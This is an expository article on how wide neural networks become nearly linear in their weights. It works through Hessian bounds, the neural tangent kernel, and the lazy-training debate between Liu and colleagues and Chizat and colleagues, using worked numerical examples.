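# Transition to Linearity in Wide Neural Networks and the Role of Large In-Degree

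## Neurons, in-degree and linearity in the weights

A neural network is a function built from many units, called neurons, with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. It is usually hard to analyse because the weights in one layer multiply quantities that depend on the weights in earlier layers. This difficulty largely disappears in some very wide networks. If every neuron beyond the first layer sums over many inputs, the output is close to a linear function of the weights across a region of weight settings that can be large enough to contain all of training. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) named this effect the transition to linearity. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (Zhu, Liu and Belkin, 2022) linked it to the number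 of inputs each neuron receives, whatever the network's layout.

### A network with nine weights

A small example network has two inputs, one layer of three hidden neurons, and one output neuron. Each input feeds into every hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron feeds into the output. Each connection has one weight, so there are six weights into the hidden neurons and three into the output.

A hidden neuron first multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its arrow, adds up the results and rescales the sum to get its pre-activation. It then applies an activation function, a fixed curve such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The output neuron here skips the activation function, so its value is its pre-activation.

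The in-degree of a neuron is the number of neurons that feed directly into it, counting the network's inputs as neurons. Each hidden neuron in the picture has in-degree 2 and the output neuron has in-degree 3. The width of a network, written $m$, is the smallest in-degree among all neurons beyond the first layer, so here $m = 3$. The first layer is excluded because its incoming values are fixed data, which makes a first-layer pre-activation exactly linear in its weights however few inputs it has. In a fully connected network, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, $m$ equals the size of the smallest hidden layer.

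The rescaling needs a rule. For a neuron $v$ with in-degree $n_v$, Zhu and colleagues write

$$\tilde f_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}} \sum_{u \to v} w_{uv} f_u, \qquad f_v = \sigma(\tilde f_v),$$

where the sum runs over the neurons $u$ with an arrow into $v$, $\tilde f_v$ is the pre-activation and $\sigma$ is the activation function. All weights start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution. This is the NTK parameterisation (the initials stand for "neural tangent kernel", of which more below). If the two inputs are 1 and 2 and a hidden neuron starts with weights 0.6 and −1.1, its pre-activation is $(0.6 - 2.2)/\sqrt{2} \approx -1.13$, and tanh turns that into about −0.81.

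The divisor is $\sqrt{n}$ because a sum of $n$ independent terms, each with mean zero and typical size one, has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by it keeps every pre-activation at a moderate size however wide the network becomes. Practitioners more often omit the divisor and start with smaller weights, of variance $1/n$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, pointed out that the two conventions can represent the same functions, though the derivatives with respect to the weights differ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The choice affects learning rates and distances in weight space, but it does not create the linearity. Liu and colleagues showed that switching conventions multiplies the kernel and the curvature by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

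### Slope, curvature and the first-order approximation

Let $w$ be the list of all weights and $f(w; x)$ the output at input $x$. The gradient $\nabla f$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the output changes as that weight moves. In the small network it has nine entries. The model Hessian $H$ is the nine-by-nine table of second derivatives. Each entry is how fast one slope changes as one weight moves. If $f$ is linear in the weights, the slopes never change and $H$ is zero.

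The spectral norm $\|H\|$ measures the size of $H$ as a single number, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the model Hessian, this is the strongest curvature in any direction. The norm depends on how the entries are arranged as well as on how big they are. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has spectral norm 0.1 if its diagonal entries are all 0.1 and the rest are zero, but 100 if every entry is 0.1.

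The model Hessian is different from the Hessian of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Much of the research on training concerns the Hessian of the loss. For example, if a model has one weight, $f = wx$, and the loss is $\tfrac12 (wx - y)^2$, then the second derivative with respect to $w$ is zero for the model and $x^2$ for the loss.

Now let $w_0$ be the starting weights. Taylor's theorem gives

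$$f(w) = \underbrace{f(w_0) + (w - w_0)^T \nabla f(w_0)}_{\text{linear in } w} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w_0)^T H(\xi)\,(w - w_0)}_{\text{remainder}},$$

where $\xi$ is some point on the straight line between $w_0$ and $w$. The first part is the first-order approximation. The remainder is the whole of the error, with nothing left out, which is why the Hessian has to be taken at $\xi$ and not at $w_0$. Inside a ball of radius $R$ around the starting weights, the remainder is at most $\tfrac12 R^2$ times the largest value of $\|H\|$ in the ball. With $R = 2$ and $\|H\|$ never above 0.01, the network and its approximation differ by at most 0.02.

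The transition to linearity means that, for a fixed $R$, the remainder goes to zero everywhere in the ball as the network widens. This is a stronger claim than that the remainder is small for tiny $R$, which is true of any smooth function. There is no reason to expect the stronger property of an arbitrary function with many parameters. For the networks that Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues studied, $\|H\|$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

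### Linear in what?

A network that is linear in its weights can still be a complicated function of its input. For example, the model $w_1 x + w_2 \sin x$ traces a wavy curve as $x$ varies, but for a fixed $x$, doubling both weights doubles the output. Training it is ordinary linear regression with $x$ and $\sin x$ as the features.

The reverse case also occurs. Chain two neurons without activation functions and the result is $w_1 w_2 x$, a straight line in $x$. Doubling both weights now quadruples the output, and the model Hessian

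$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has spectral norm $|x|$, which is not zero. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, drew this contrast between so-called deep linear networks, which are linear in their inputs only, and wide networks, which become linear in their weights and usually stay nonlinear in their inputs. (Strictly, "linear" here allows a constant term, such as the output at the starting weights.)

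### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the weight gradients at two inputs:

$$K(x, z) = \nabla f(w; x)^T\, \nabla f(w; z).$$

The tangent kernel $K(x, z)$ measures how much a small training step on input $z$ also changes the output at input $x$. If the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the two inputs are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the output at $x$ to first order. For $n$ training inputs, the kernel values form an $n \times n$ matrix, also written $K$.

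Its importance comes from a short calculation. Let $r_i = f(w; x_i) - y_i$ be the residual on example $i$, the gap between output and target, and let the loss be $\tfrac12 \sum_i r_i^2$. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training that moves the weights continuously downhill on the loss,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_j r_j\, \nabla f(w; x_j) \qquad \text{(go downhill)}$$

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = \nabla f(w; x_i)^T \frac{dw}{dt} \qquad \text{(chain rule)}$$

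$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, r_j, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r' = -K r.$$

These equations hold for any differentiable model, wide or not. But $K$ generally depends on the weights, so it changes during training, and the last equation is then not much easier to solve than the original problem.

If $K$ stays constant, the equation has the exact solution $r(t) = e^{-Kt} r(0)$. Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and the errors in that pattern shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the matching eigenvalue. Take two examples with

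$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An error that the two examples share has eigenvalue 3, and an error with opposite signs on the two has eigenvalue 1, so the shared error decays three times as fast. When every eigenvalue is positive, all residuals go to zero. Convergence proofs that use the kernel start from this fact.

A constant kernel also settles the predictions on new inputs. After unlimited training the output at a new input $x$ is

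$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - K(x, X)\, K^{-1} r(0),$$

where $f_0$ is the network at its starting weights, $X$ stands for the training inputs and $K(x, X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each of them. This is kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning. Normally the user picks the kernel; here the architecture supplies it. The main expense, as Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, observes, is inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$.

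Halverson criticises the solution because with a frozen kernel "nothing happening inside the network during training affects the evolution". Huang and Deng (2026) also argue, in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that a fixed kernel cannot describe feature learning, in which a network reorganises its internal representations to suit the data.

The simple exponential also depends on squared loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the equation for the outputs is nonlinear even when $K$ is constant, and fitting the labels perfectly would require infinite outputs. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that wide networks keep a nearly constant kernel under this loss if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Without the penalty, the kernel still stays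 nearly constant if the targets give every class a positive probability.

### The discoveries of 2018 and 2019

Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in 2018 and proved two results about fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width. First, the kernel at the random starting weights converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. Second, the kernel stays at that function over any finite period of training, provided the total size of the training signal stays bounded, as it does for squared loss. For convenience, their proof sends the layers to infinite width one after another, which doesn't match any real network, but they expected the result to hold when all layers grow together.

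They also trained finite four-layer networks for 200 steps of gradient descent. The kernel grew visibly at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, the two largest kernel eigenvalues were 0.0457 and 0.00108, so if the kernel stays constant, the first pattern of errors fades about 42 times as fast as the second. They suggested that gaps like this are a reason to stop training early, because the patterns that fade slowly are often the noisy ones.

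The 2018 result describes the outputs. Lee and colleagues then studied the weights and showed that a wide network stays close to its first-order Taylor approximation when both are trained in the same way. For hidden layers of equal width $n$, squared loss and a learning rate below an explicit threshold, the gap between the two outputs is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training, with probability close to one over the initial weights. The theorem assumes that the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue on the training data.

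They also went beyond the theorem by training a wide residual network, a convolutional image classifier with connections that skip layers, on all 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. With 1,024 channels per layer, the network and its linear approximation had nearly the same training curves. This is good evidence that the effect extends to finite networks and realistic data. However, the network was deliberately very wide, and the gap between it and the approximation grew with the size of the dataset. Under cross-entropy loss, the approximation could also become much less accurate late in training.

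### Constant kernel and linear model

Both of these results concern what happens during training. Liu and colleagues observed that the kernel is defined by the model alone, without reference to a loss or a training algorithm. Whether the kernel is constant in $w$ therefore depends only on the model, and they show that it is constant if and only if the model is linear in $w$. They note that this was already known in mathematics, but that they had not seen it in the machine-learning literature.

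If $f$ is linear in the weights, its gradient at each input does not depend on $w$, so the inner products of these gradients do not depend on $w$ either.

The other half is less obvious, because the kernel discards information. Setting $z = x$ shows that a constant kernel fixes the length of the gradient, $\|\nabla f\| = c$, but it does not directly fix the direction. If the gradients at all inputs rotated together, their lengths and every inner product between them would stay the same. It remains to show why this cannot happen.

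The gradients must all belong to a single function defined on the whole weight space. Since the gradient has norm $c$ everywhere, $f$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between any two points. A path that starts at $w_0$ and follows the gradient uphill raises $f$ by exactly $c$ per unit of length, the maximum rate. If the path curved, the straight line between two of its points would be shorter, and $f$ would have to rise faster than $c$ along it, which is impossible. So the path is a straight line in the direction $g = \nabla f(w_0)$, and $f(w_0 + tg) = f(w_0) + c^2 t$ for every $t$, positive or negative.

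Now take any other point $v$ with the same output as $w_0$. The outputs at $v$ and at $w_0 + tg$ differ by $c^2 |t|$, so the two points are at least $c|t|$ apart. Squaring this and cancelling the terms in $t^2$ leaves

$$2t\,(v - w_0)^T g \le \|v - w_0\|^2 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, with either sign, $(v - w_0)^T g$ must be zero. All the weight settings that share an output therefore lie in a hyperplane perpendicular to the gradient. The hyperplanes for different outputs never meet, so they are parallel, and $f$ is linear.

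The argument takes $t$ to infinity, so it needs the whole weight space. On a ball, the equivalence between a constant kernel and linearity can fail. For example, let $f(w)$ be the distance from $w$ to a fixed point outside the ball. Its gradient has norm 1 everywhere in the ball, so the kernel is constant there, but the weights that give the same output lie on spheres, so $f$ is not linear. On a ball around the starting weights, it is safer to control the curvature directly by bounding the norm of the model Hessian $H$. Liu and colleagues showed that if $\|H\|$ stays below $\varepsilon$ throughout a ball of radius $R$, each gradient changes by at most $\varepsilon R$, and the kernel, as a product of two gradients, changes by an amount of order $\varepsilon R$. The same bound limits the Taylor remainder to $\tfrac12 \varepsilon R^2$, so a small Hessian keeps the kernel nearly constant and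 the network nearly linear.

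## What must be small, worked out for a two-layer network

The Taylor remainder is at most $\tfrac12 R^2$ times the largest Hessian norm in the ball, so a network is nearly linear there if its Hessian is small. The gradient must also stay moderate in size while the Hessian shrinks. Multiplying any network's output by 0.001 shrinks both a thousandfold, which brings the network no closer to linear in any sense that matters for learning. The ball must also be large enough to contain training, because a good approximation near the starting weights is of little use once the weights have moved away. For a network with one hidden layer, a page of algebra gives the three quantities needed to check these conditions, which are the Hessian norm, the gradient norm and the distance the weights move.

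### A diagonal Hessian

Liu and colleagues start from the network

$$f(w; x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{i=1}^m v_i\, \sigma(w_i x),$$

where the input $x$ is a single number and $m$ is the number of hidden neurons. The hidden weights $w_i$ start as independent standard normal numbers and change during training. Each output weight $v_i$ is 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The output neuron has in-degree $m$. Each hidden neuron has in-degree 1, which does no harm in the first layer.

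The slope of the output with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\, v_i\, x\, \sigma'(w_i x).$$

This slope depends on $w_i$ and on no other weight. Moving $w_2$ leaves the slope for $w_1$ as it was, so every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is zero. The diagonal entries are

$$H_{ii} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\, v_i\, x^2\, \sigma''(w_i x).$$

A diagonal matrix stretches vectors most along the axis with the largest entry, so the spectral norm is simply the size of that entry. If the second derivative of the activation function never exceeds $\beta$ in size, then

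$$\|H\| \le \frac{\beta x^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

No probability enters here, and the bound holds at every weight setting, so nobody has to check separately that it survives throughout the ball. (In deeper networks that check is most of the work.)

The gradient behaves differently. Its squared norm is

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \frac{x^2}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma'(w_i x)^2,$$

which is an average over the $m$ neurons. As $m$ grows, the average settles at a fixed positive value.

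For tanh, the second derivative is at most $4/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.77$ in absolute value. With $x = 1$, the average of $\sigma'^2$ is about 0.46 at any large width, so the gradient norm is about 0.68. The Hessian norm is at most 0.077 with 100 neurons and 0.0077 with 10,000. In a ball of radius 1, the network therefore differs from its first-order approximation by at most about 0.038 with 100 neurons and 0.0038 with 10,000.

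In the same formula, the error falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many neurons. The error also grows as $R^2$, so doubling the radius takes sixteen times as many neurons to keep the same error. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes about 148,000 neurons at $R = 1$ and about 2.4 million at $R = 2$. These are worst cases, but they suggest why a network can be wide by ordinary standards and still not be very linear.

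Fixing the output weights makes the algebra short, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the $v_i$ train as well, each neuron contributes a 2-by-2 block to the Hessian,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\begin{pmatrix} v_i x^2 \sigma''(w_i x) & x\,\sigma'(w_i x) \\ x\,\sigma'(w_i x) & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and entries that link two different neurons are still zero. The norm of the whole matrix is then the norm of the largest block. In a ball of radius 1 no output weight can grow beyond 2 in size, and for tanh with $x = 1$ the Hessian norm is at most about $1.8/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons the remainder is at most about 0.009. The constant has more than doubled but the rate has not changed.

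### Adding up ten thousand small moves

A numerical example helps show why the second derivative shrinks with width when the first does not. Suppose $m = 10{,}000$ and the weights move a total distance of 1, spread evenly among them. Each weight then moves by 0.01, since $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$. Suppose also that each weight moves in whichever direction raises the output.

To first order, each neuron contributes about 0.00006, the product of its output scaling (0.01), the slope of tanh at its weight (about 0.61 on average), and the move in its weight (0.01). Ten thousand such contributions add up to about 0.61, a change large enough to matter. The second-order contribution of each neuron is at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 0.77 \times 0.01^2$, which is less than 0.0000004, so ten thousand of them add up to less than 0.004. These second-order contributions have random signs and mostly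 cancel, so when the move is spread evenly across the neurons, as it is here, their total is typically about 0.00003.

If the weights move by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, the linear effects are at most of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum |\delta_i|$ and the quadratic effects at most of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum \delta_i^2$. The sum of squares is always the squared distance moved, while the sum of absolute values can be as large as $\sqrt m$ times the distance, which happens when all the weights move equally far. Spreading a move of fixed length evenly over more weights therefore raises the linear bound but leaves the quadratic bound unchanged.

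If the whole unit of movement goes into a single weight instead, the output follows a tanh curve, and a straight line approximates it poorly. But that neuron's contribution to the output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so the error is also tiny. Width limits how much any one neuron's curvature can affect the output, without making the neuron itself more linear.

Liu and colleagues express this as a gap between two ways of measuring the same vector. Write $\alpha_i = \sigma(w_i x)$ for the value of hidden neuron $i$. The vector $\partial f / \partial \alpha$ lists how strongly the output responds to each hidden neuron, and here its entries are $v_i / \sqrt m$. For any direction $u$ of length 1,

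$$|u^T H u| = \Big| \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}\, x^2 \sigma''(w_i x)\, u_i^2 \Big| \le \beta x^2 \max_i \Big| \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} \Big|,$$

because the $u_i^2$ add up to 1. So the largest entry of $\partial f/\partial\alpha$, its maximum norm, controls the Hessian. The gradient involves the squares of all the entries,

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \sum_i \Big( \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} \Big)^2 x^2 \sigma'(w_i x)^2,$$

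and so its size follows the Euclidean norm. The maximum norm of $\partial f/\partial\alpha$ is $1/\sqrt m$ and the Euclidean norm is 1. A factor of $\sqrt m$ is the largest gap that these two norms can have in $m$ dimensions, and it occurs when all the entries are equal in size.

The gap closes if one neuron dominates. If the first of the 10,000 hidden neurons has an output weight of 100 instead of 1, the entry $\partial f / \partial \alpha_1$ is 1, the Hessian norm can be as high as 0.77, and the remainder in a ball of radius 1 can reach 0.38. The other 9,999 neurons do not reduce that remainder. So in addition to a large in-degree, the incoming connections must have comparable strength, which random starting weights ensure.

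### Assembling weak sub-models

Very little in this argument was about neurons. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks Is an Emerging Property*, stated it for any large collection of separate models. Their "assembly model" is

$$f(\theta; x) = \frac{1}{s(m)} \sum_{i=1}^m v_i\, g_i(w_i; x),$$

where each $g_i$ is a sub-model with its own list of weights $w_i$, no two sub-models share a weight, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The coefficients $v_i$ are all 1, or random signs. The scaling factor $s(m)$ keeps the output at a moderate size as $m$ grows.

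The theorem makes two assumptions. Each sub-model is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance its weights move. And no sub-model dominates: the median of the sizes $|g_i|$ is at least a fixed fraction of the largest, and the largest stays between two positive constants. The conclusion is that anywhere within distance $R$ of any starting point, the second-order remainder is at most

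$$\frac{\beta R^2}{2\, s(m)}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the sub-models share no weights, so the Hessian of $f$ is block diagonal, with one block per sub-model, each with a factor $v_i / s(m)$. The remainder is therefore a sum of $m$ remainders, and sub-model $i$ contributes at most $\frac{\beta}{2 s(m)} \|\Delta w_i\|^2$, where $\Delta w_i$ is the change in its weights. The terms $\|\Delta w_i\|^2$ add up to the squared distance moved by the whole weight vector, which is at most $R^2$, so the total remainder is at most $\frac{\beta R^2}{2 s(m)}$. With $g_i = \tanh(w_i)$, $\beta = 0.77$ and $s(m) = \sqrt m$, the theorem gives the same 0.038 and 0.0038 as the direct calculation.

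The assumption about dominance justifies the size of $s(m)$ and isn't used in those three steps. If the $g_i$ have comparable sizes and random signs, their sum is typically of order $\sqrt m$, so $s(m)$ has to grow like $\sqrt m$ to keep the output moderate, and the bound goes to zero. Suppose instead that $g_1$ is of order 1 and all the others are of order $1/\sqrt m$. Then the sum is of order 1, so $s(m) = 1$ is the natural choice, and the bound stays at $\tfrac12 \beta R^2$ however many sub-models there are.

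A sub-model can be quite complicated. For example, a model could consist of 10,000 separate copies of a small network with nine weights, each with its own random start, whose outputs are added with random signs and divided by 100. If each copy has $\beta = 2$ in the region of interest, a single copy can differ from its linear approximation by as much as 1 in a ball of radius 1, while the combined model differs from its own by at most 0.01. The copies have to train together, on one loss for the total, whereas ordinary methods of combining models, such as bagging and boosting, train each one separately.

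For a two-layer network, sub-model $i$ is the hidden neuron $i$ together with its output weight, $g_i = u_i\, \sigma(w_i^T x)$, so the theorem covers training both layers, provided the output weights $u_i$ stay bounded. If the fixed coefficients $v_i$ are normal random numbers instead of signs, the largest grows slowly with $m$, and the remainder is of order $\log m / \sqrt m$ with high probability. The main restriction is that the sub-models may not share weights. Neurons in deeper layers share all the weights below them, so Liu and colleagues also rely on the fact that the gradients of neurons in one wide layer are nearly orthogonal.

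### How far the weights travel

A rival explanation of the constant kernel is that the weights of a wide network barely move during training, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. Individual weights do barely move in the two-layer network, where gradient descent changes each one by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. Lee and colleagues noted that in wide networks each weight and each hidden activation changes by a vanishingly small amount, but that these changes together produce a finite change in the output. Jacot and colleagues made a similar remark about the hidden activations, and added that their collective variation allows the lower layers to learn.

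But the remainder depends on the Euclidean distance that the whole weight vector moves, and Liu and colleagues showed that this distance cannot vanish. Suppose training ends at weights $w^*$ where the output at $x$ equals the target $y$. Along the straight line from $w_0$ to $w^*$, the output changes per unit of distance by no more than the largest gradient norm. The total change along the line is $|f(w_0; x) - y|$, so

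$$\|w^* - w_0\| \;\ge\; \frac{|f(w_0; x) - y|}{\sup_w \|\nabla f(w; x)\|}.$$

In the tanh network with $x = 1$, the gradient norm never exceeds 1, because the slope of tanh never does. The weight vector must therefore move a distance of at least 0.5 to correct an error of 0.5, however many weights there are. With 10,000 weights, the starting vector has length about 100, so a move of 0.5 is half a percent of its length. The movement is small only per weight or relative to the starting length, and neither quantity appears in the Taylor remainder.

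A stronger objection is that the kernel can change a great deal even when the weights move by the same amount. Liu and colleagues apply a nonlinear function to the output of a wide network, keep the weights and their changes the same, and find that the kernel no longer stays constant at any width. The size of the weight changes therefore cannot be what makes the first network linear.

The Euclidean distance depends on the convention for the weights. Without the divisor in each neuron's sum, the distance is of order $1/\sqrt m$ and vanishes as the width grows, but the Hessian norm then grows like $\sqrt m$, so the remainder is the same as before. The claim that "the weights barely move" is therefore true only under the convention without the divisor.

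Hao Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, found a related trap while turning a convergence proof for two-layer networks into a form that a computer can check. Informal proofs often don't specify which norm they use on the weights, but the proof checker required a choice. One option is the sup norm, which measures a move by the largest change in any single neuron. This is the norm in which a wide network moves very little.

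In the sup norm, however, the Hessian is large. A move of size 1 may now shift every neuron by 1 at the same time. Zhu's network trains both layers, so its second-order change includes a mixed part,

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m} \sum_{j=1}^m \delta a_j\, \sigma'(w_j^T x + b_j)\, (\delta w_j^T x),$$

where $\delta a_j$ and $\delta w_j$ are the changes in the output weight and the hidden weights of neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a fixed offset. Take all the $w_j$ and $b_j$ to be zero, raise every output weight by 1, and move every hidden weight vector by one unit in the direction of $x$. Each of the $m$ terms equals $\sigma'(0)\|x\|$, so the total is $2\sqrt m\, \sigma'(0)\|x\|$. For tanh with an input of length 1 and $m = 10{,}000$, that is 200. Zhu showed that the Hessian norm in this geometry is of order $\sqrt m$, whereas the Euclidean Hessian norm is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

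A proof that combines the sup-norm Hessian with a movement bound of order 1 therefore gives an error of order $\sqrt m$, which is useless. With Euclidean norms for both, the error is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The sup-norm calculation was done by hand, while the proof checker has verified the Euclidean Hessian bound. Zhu states that the problem is with the method of proof and does not mean that training departs from the linear approximation. One can repair the sup-norm proof with another result from the same paper, that each neuron moves by only order $1/\sqrt m$ during training. Squaring that and multiplying by $\sqrt m$ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ again.

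| How to measure the weights | Distance travelled | Hessian norm | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm, NTK parameterisation | 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Sup norm, NTK parameterisation | $1/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Euclidean norm, no divisor, starting variance $1/m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |

All the entries are orders of magnitude. The mistake to avoid is taking the distance from one row and the Hessian from another.

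### The lazy-training criterion

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) challenged the width explanation on different grounds. They called it "lazy training" when a model and its linear approximation, trained side by side, stay close until training stops. They argued that this depends less on the number of weights than on the scale of the output, which people often choose without noticing.

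They derived a criterion from a single small step of gradient descent. The step lowers the loss by some fraction, and it changes the gradient of the model by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls a good deal while the gradient hardly changes. For squared loss, comparing the two fractions leads to the condition

$$\kappa = \underbrace{|f(w_0) - y|}_{A} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\|H(w_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(w_0)\|^2}}_{B} \;\ll\; 1.$$

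With several training examples, norms over all the examples replace the absolute value and the gradient norm. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training. The labels $A$ and $B$ come from Liu and colleagues.

$\kappa$ estimates how much the gradient will have turned or stretched by the end of training, relative to its own size. To remove an error of $A$, the weights must move a distance of about $A / \|\nabla f\|$, which changes the gradient by about $\|H\| A / \|\nabla f\|$. Dividing this change by the size of the gradient gives $\kappa = \|H\| A / \|\nabla f\|^2$. In the tanh network with $x = 1$ and an initial error of 1, $\kappa$ is at most about $1.66/\sqrt m$, or 0.17 with 100 neurons and 0.017 with 10,000.

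Chizat and colleagues then observed that one can make $\kappa$ small without a wide network. For example, the model $h(w) = w + \tfrac12 w^2$ has a single weight. If it starts at $w = 0$ and the target is 1, training stops at $w \approx 0.73$, where the linear term supplies 0.73 of the output and the quadratic term 0.27, so the model is far from linear over the path. If the output is multiplied by 100 and the target stays at 1, training stops at $w \approx 0.00995$, where the linear term supplies 0.995 and the quadratic term 0.005, so the model trains almost exactly like a linear one despite having only one weight.

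Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$, as long as the initial output is zero. Otherwise the initial output grows with $\alpha$, and so does the initial error. Subtracting the initial output from the model makes it start at zero, as does giving every hidden neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. The scale factor can also come from the starting weights. In a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, doubling all the starting weights has the same effect on $\kappa$ as multiplying the output by four.

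Scaling the output can also make a real network of ordinary depth lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images with its output multiplied by factors from 1 to 10 million. As the factor grew, a larger share of hidden neurons stayed active on the same inputs as at the start of training, which is a sign of linear behaviour, and accuracy fell to a plateau. In a version with eight times as many channels, the largest factor brought that share to 100%, and test accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training.

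Liu and colleagues accept that rescaling produces lazy training but deny that it explains the networks in which Jacot and colleagues first saw a constant kernel. Those networks start with an output of order 1, not zero, and have no large factor multiplying it. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ also changes the problem, since it is equivalent to dividing the targets by $\alpha$, and generally leads to a different solution. On their account, rescaling makes only $A$ small, and width makes only $B$ small.

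The second half of that account is right, and Chizat and colleagues would have no quarrel with it. For two-layer networks with output scaling $a(m)$, in place of the $1/\sqrt m$ above, they proved themselves that the expected value of $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{m\, a(m)},$$

if each neuron's contribution averages to zero at the start. With $a(m) = 1/\sqrt m$, both terms are $1/\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not rely on rescaling. Chizat and colleagues also wrote that they do not deny lazy behaviour in very wide networks with standard starting weights. Their claim is that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

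The first half is partly a matter of bookkeeping. If one counts $\alpha f$ as the model and keeps the targets as they are, then $A$ stays the same under rescaling and it is $B$ that falls by a factor of $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues get the opposite answer by counting $f$ as the model and shrinking the targets. A less slippery way to split the criterion is

$$\kappa = \frac{\|H\|}{\|\nabla f\|} \times \frac{A}{\|\nabla f\|},$$

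the curvature relative to the slope, times the distance that training has to cover. Multiplying the output by a constant leaves the first factor unchanged. For an initial error of 1, the examples so far compare as follows, with one addition, the tanh network with its output divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$.

| Model | Curvature relative to slope | Distance to cover | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
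| Tanh network, output divided by $\sqrt m$ | $1.13/\sqrt m$ | 1.47 | $1.66/\sqrt m$ |
| Tanh network, output divided by $m$ | $1.13/\sqrt m$ | $1.47\sqrt m$ | 1.66 |
| One weight, output multiplied by $\alpha$ | 1 | $1/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha$ |

(For the tanh networks, the curvature and $\kappa$ are upper bounds.)

On this accounting, Liu and colleagues are right about the model. A wide network is close to linear in a ball of fixed radius because it has many neurons of comparable strength, and the output scale doesn't change that. The one-weight model lacks this property. Its curvature relative to its slope is 1 for every $\alpha$, and it trains like a linear model only because its weight moves a very short distance before training stops. Chizat and colleagues are right that the output scale matters for training, because it affects the gradient norm and therefore whether the weights stay inside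 the ball. With an output scale of $1/m$, the distance the weights move grows as fast as the curvature shrinks, so extra width no longer reduces $\kappa$.

*Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid* (Boix-Adserà and Littwin, 2023) makes the connection between width and scale explicit. Dividing the network's output by $m$ gives the mean-field parameterisation, and multiplying that output by $\alpha = \sqrt m$ gives the NTK parameterisation. The width of an NTK network therefore does bring a scale factor with it, but width also makes that factor safe to use. With random signs, the terms in the mean-field network's output largely cancel, leaving an initial output of order $1/\sqrt m$, so multiplying by $\sqrt m$ only brings it to order 1. A small network cannot rely on this cancellation, so it needs a specially arranged initialisation.

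For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues had bounded the gap between a model and its linear approximation by a quantity proportional to $T^2$, where $T$ is the training time. Boix-Adserà and Littwin improved this to a bound proportional to $T$, and they used a quadratic model with one weight, much like the one above, to prove that no better rate is possible in general. For a two-layer NTK network with a smooth, bounded activation function, the gap is at most of order $T/\sqrt m$, so training four times as long requires sixteen times the width to keep the same guarantee.

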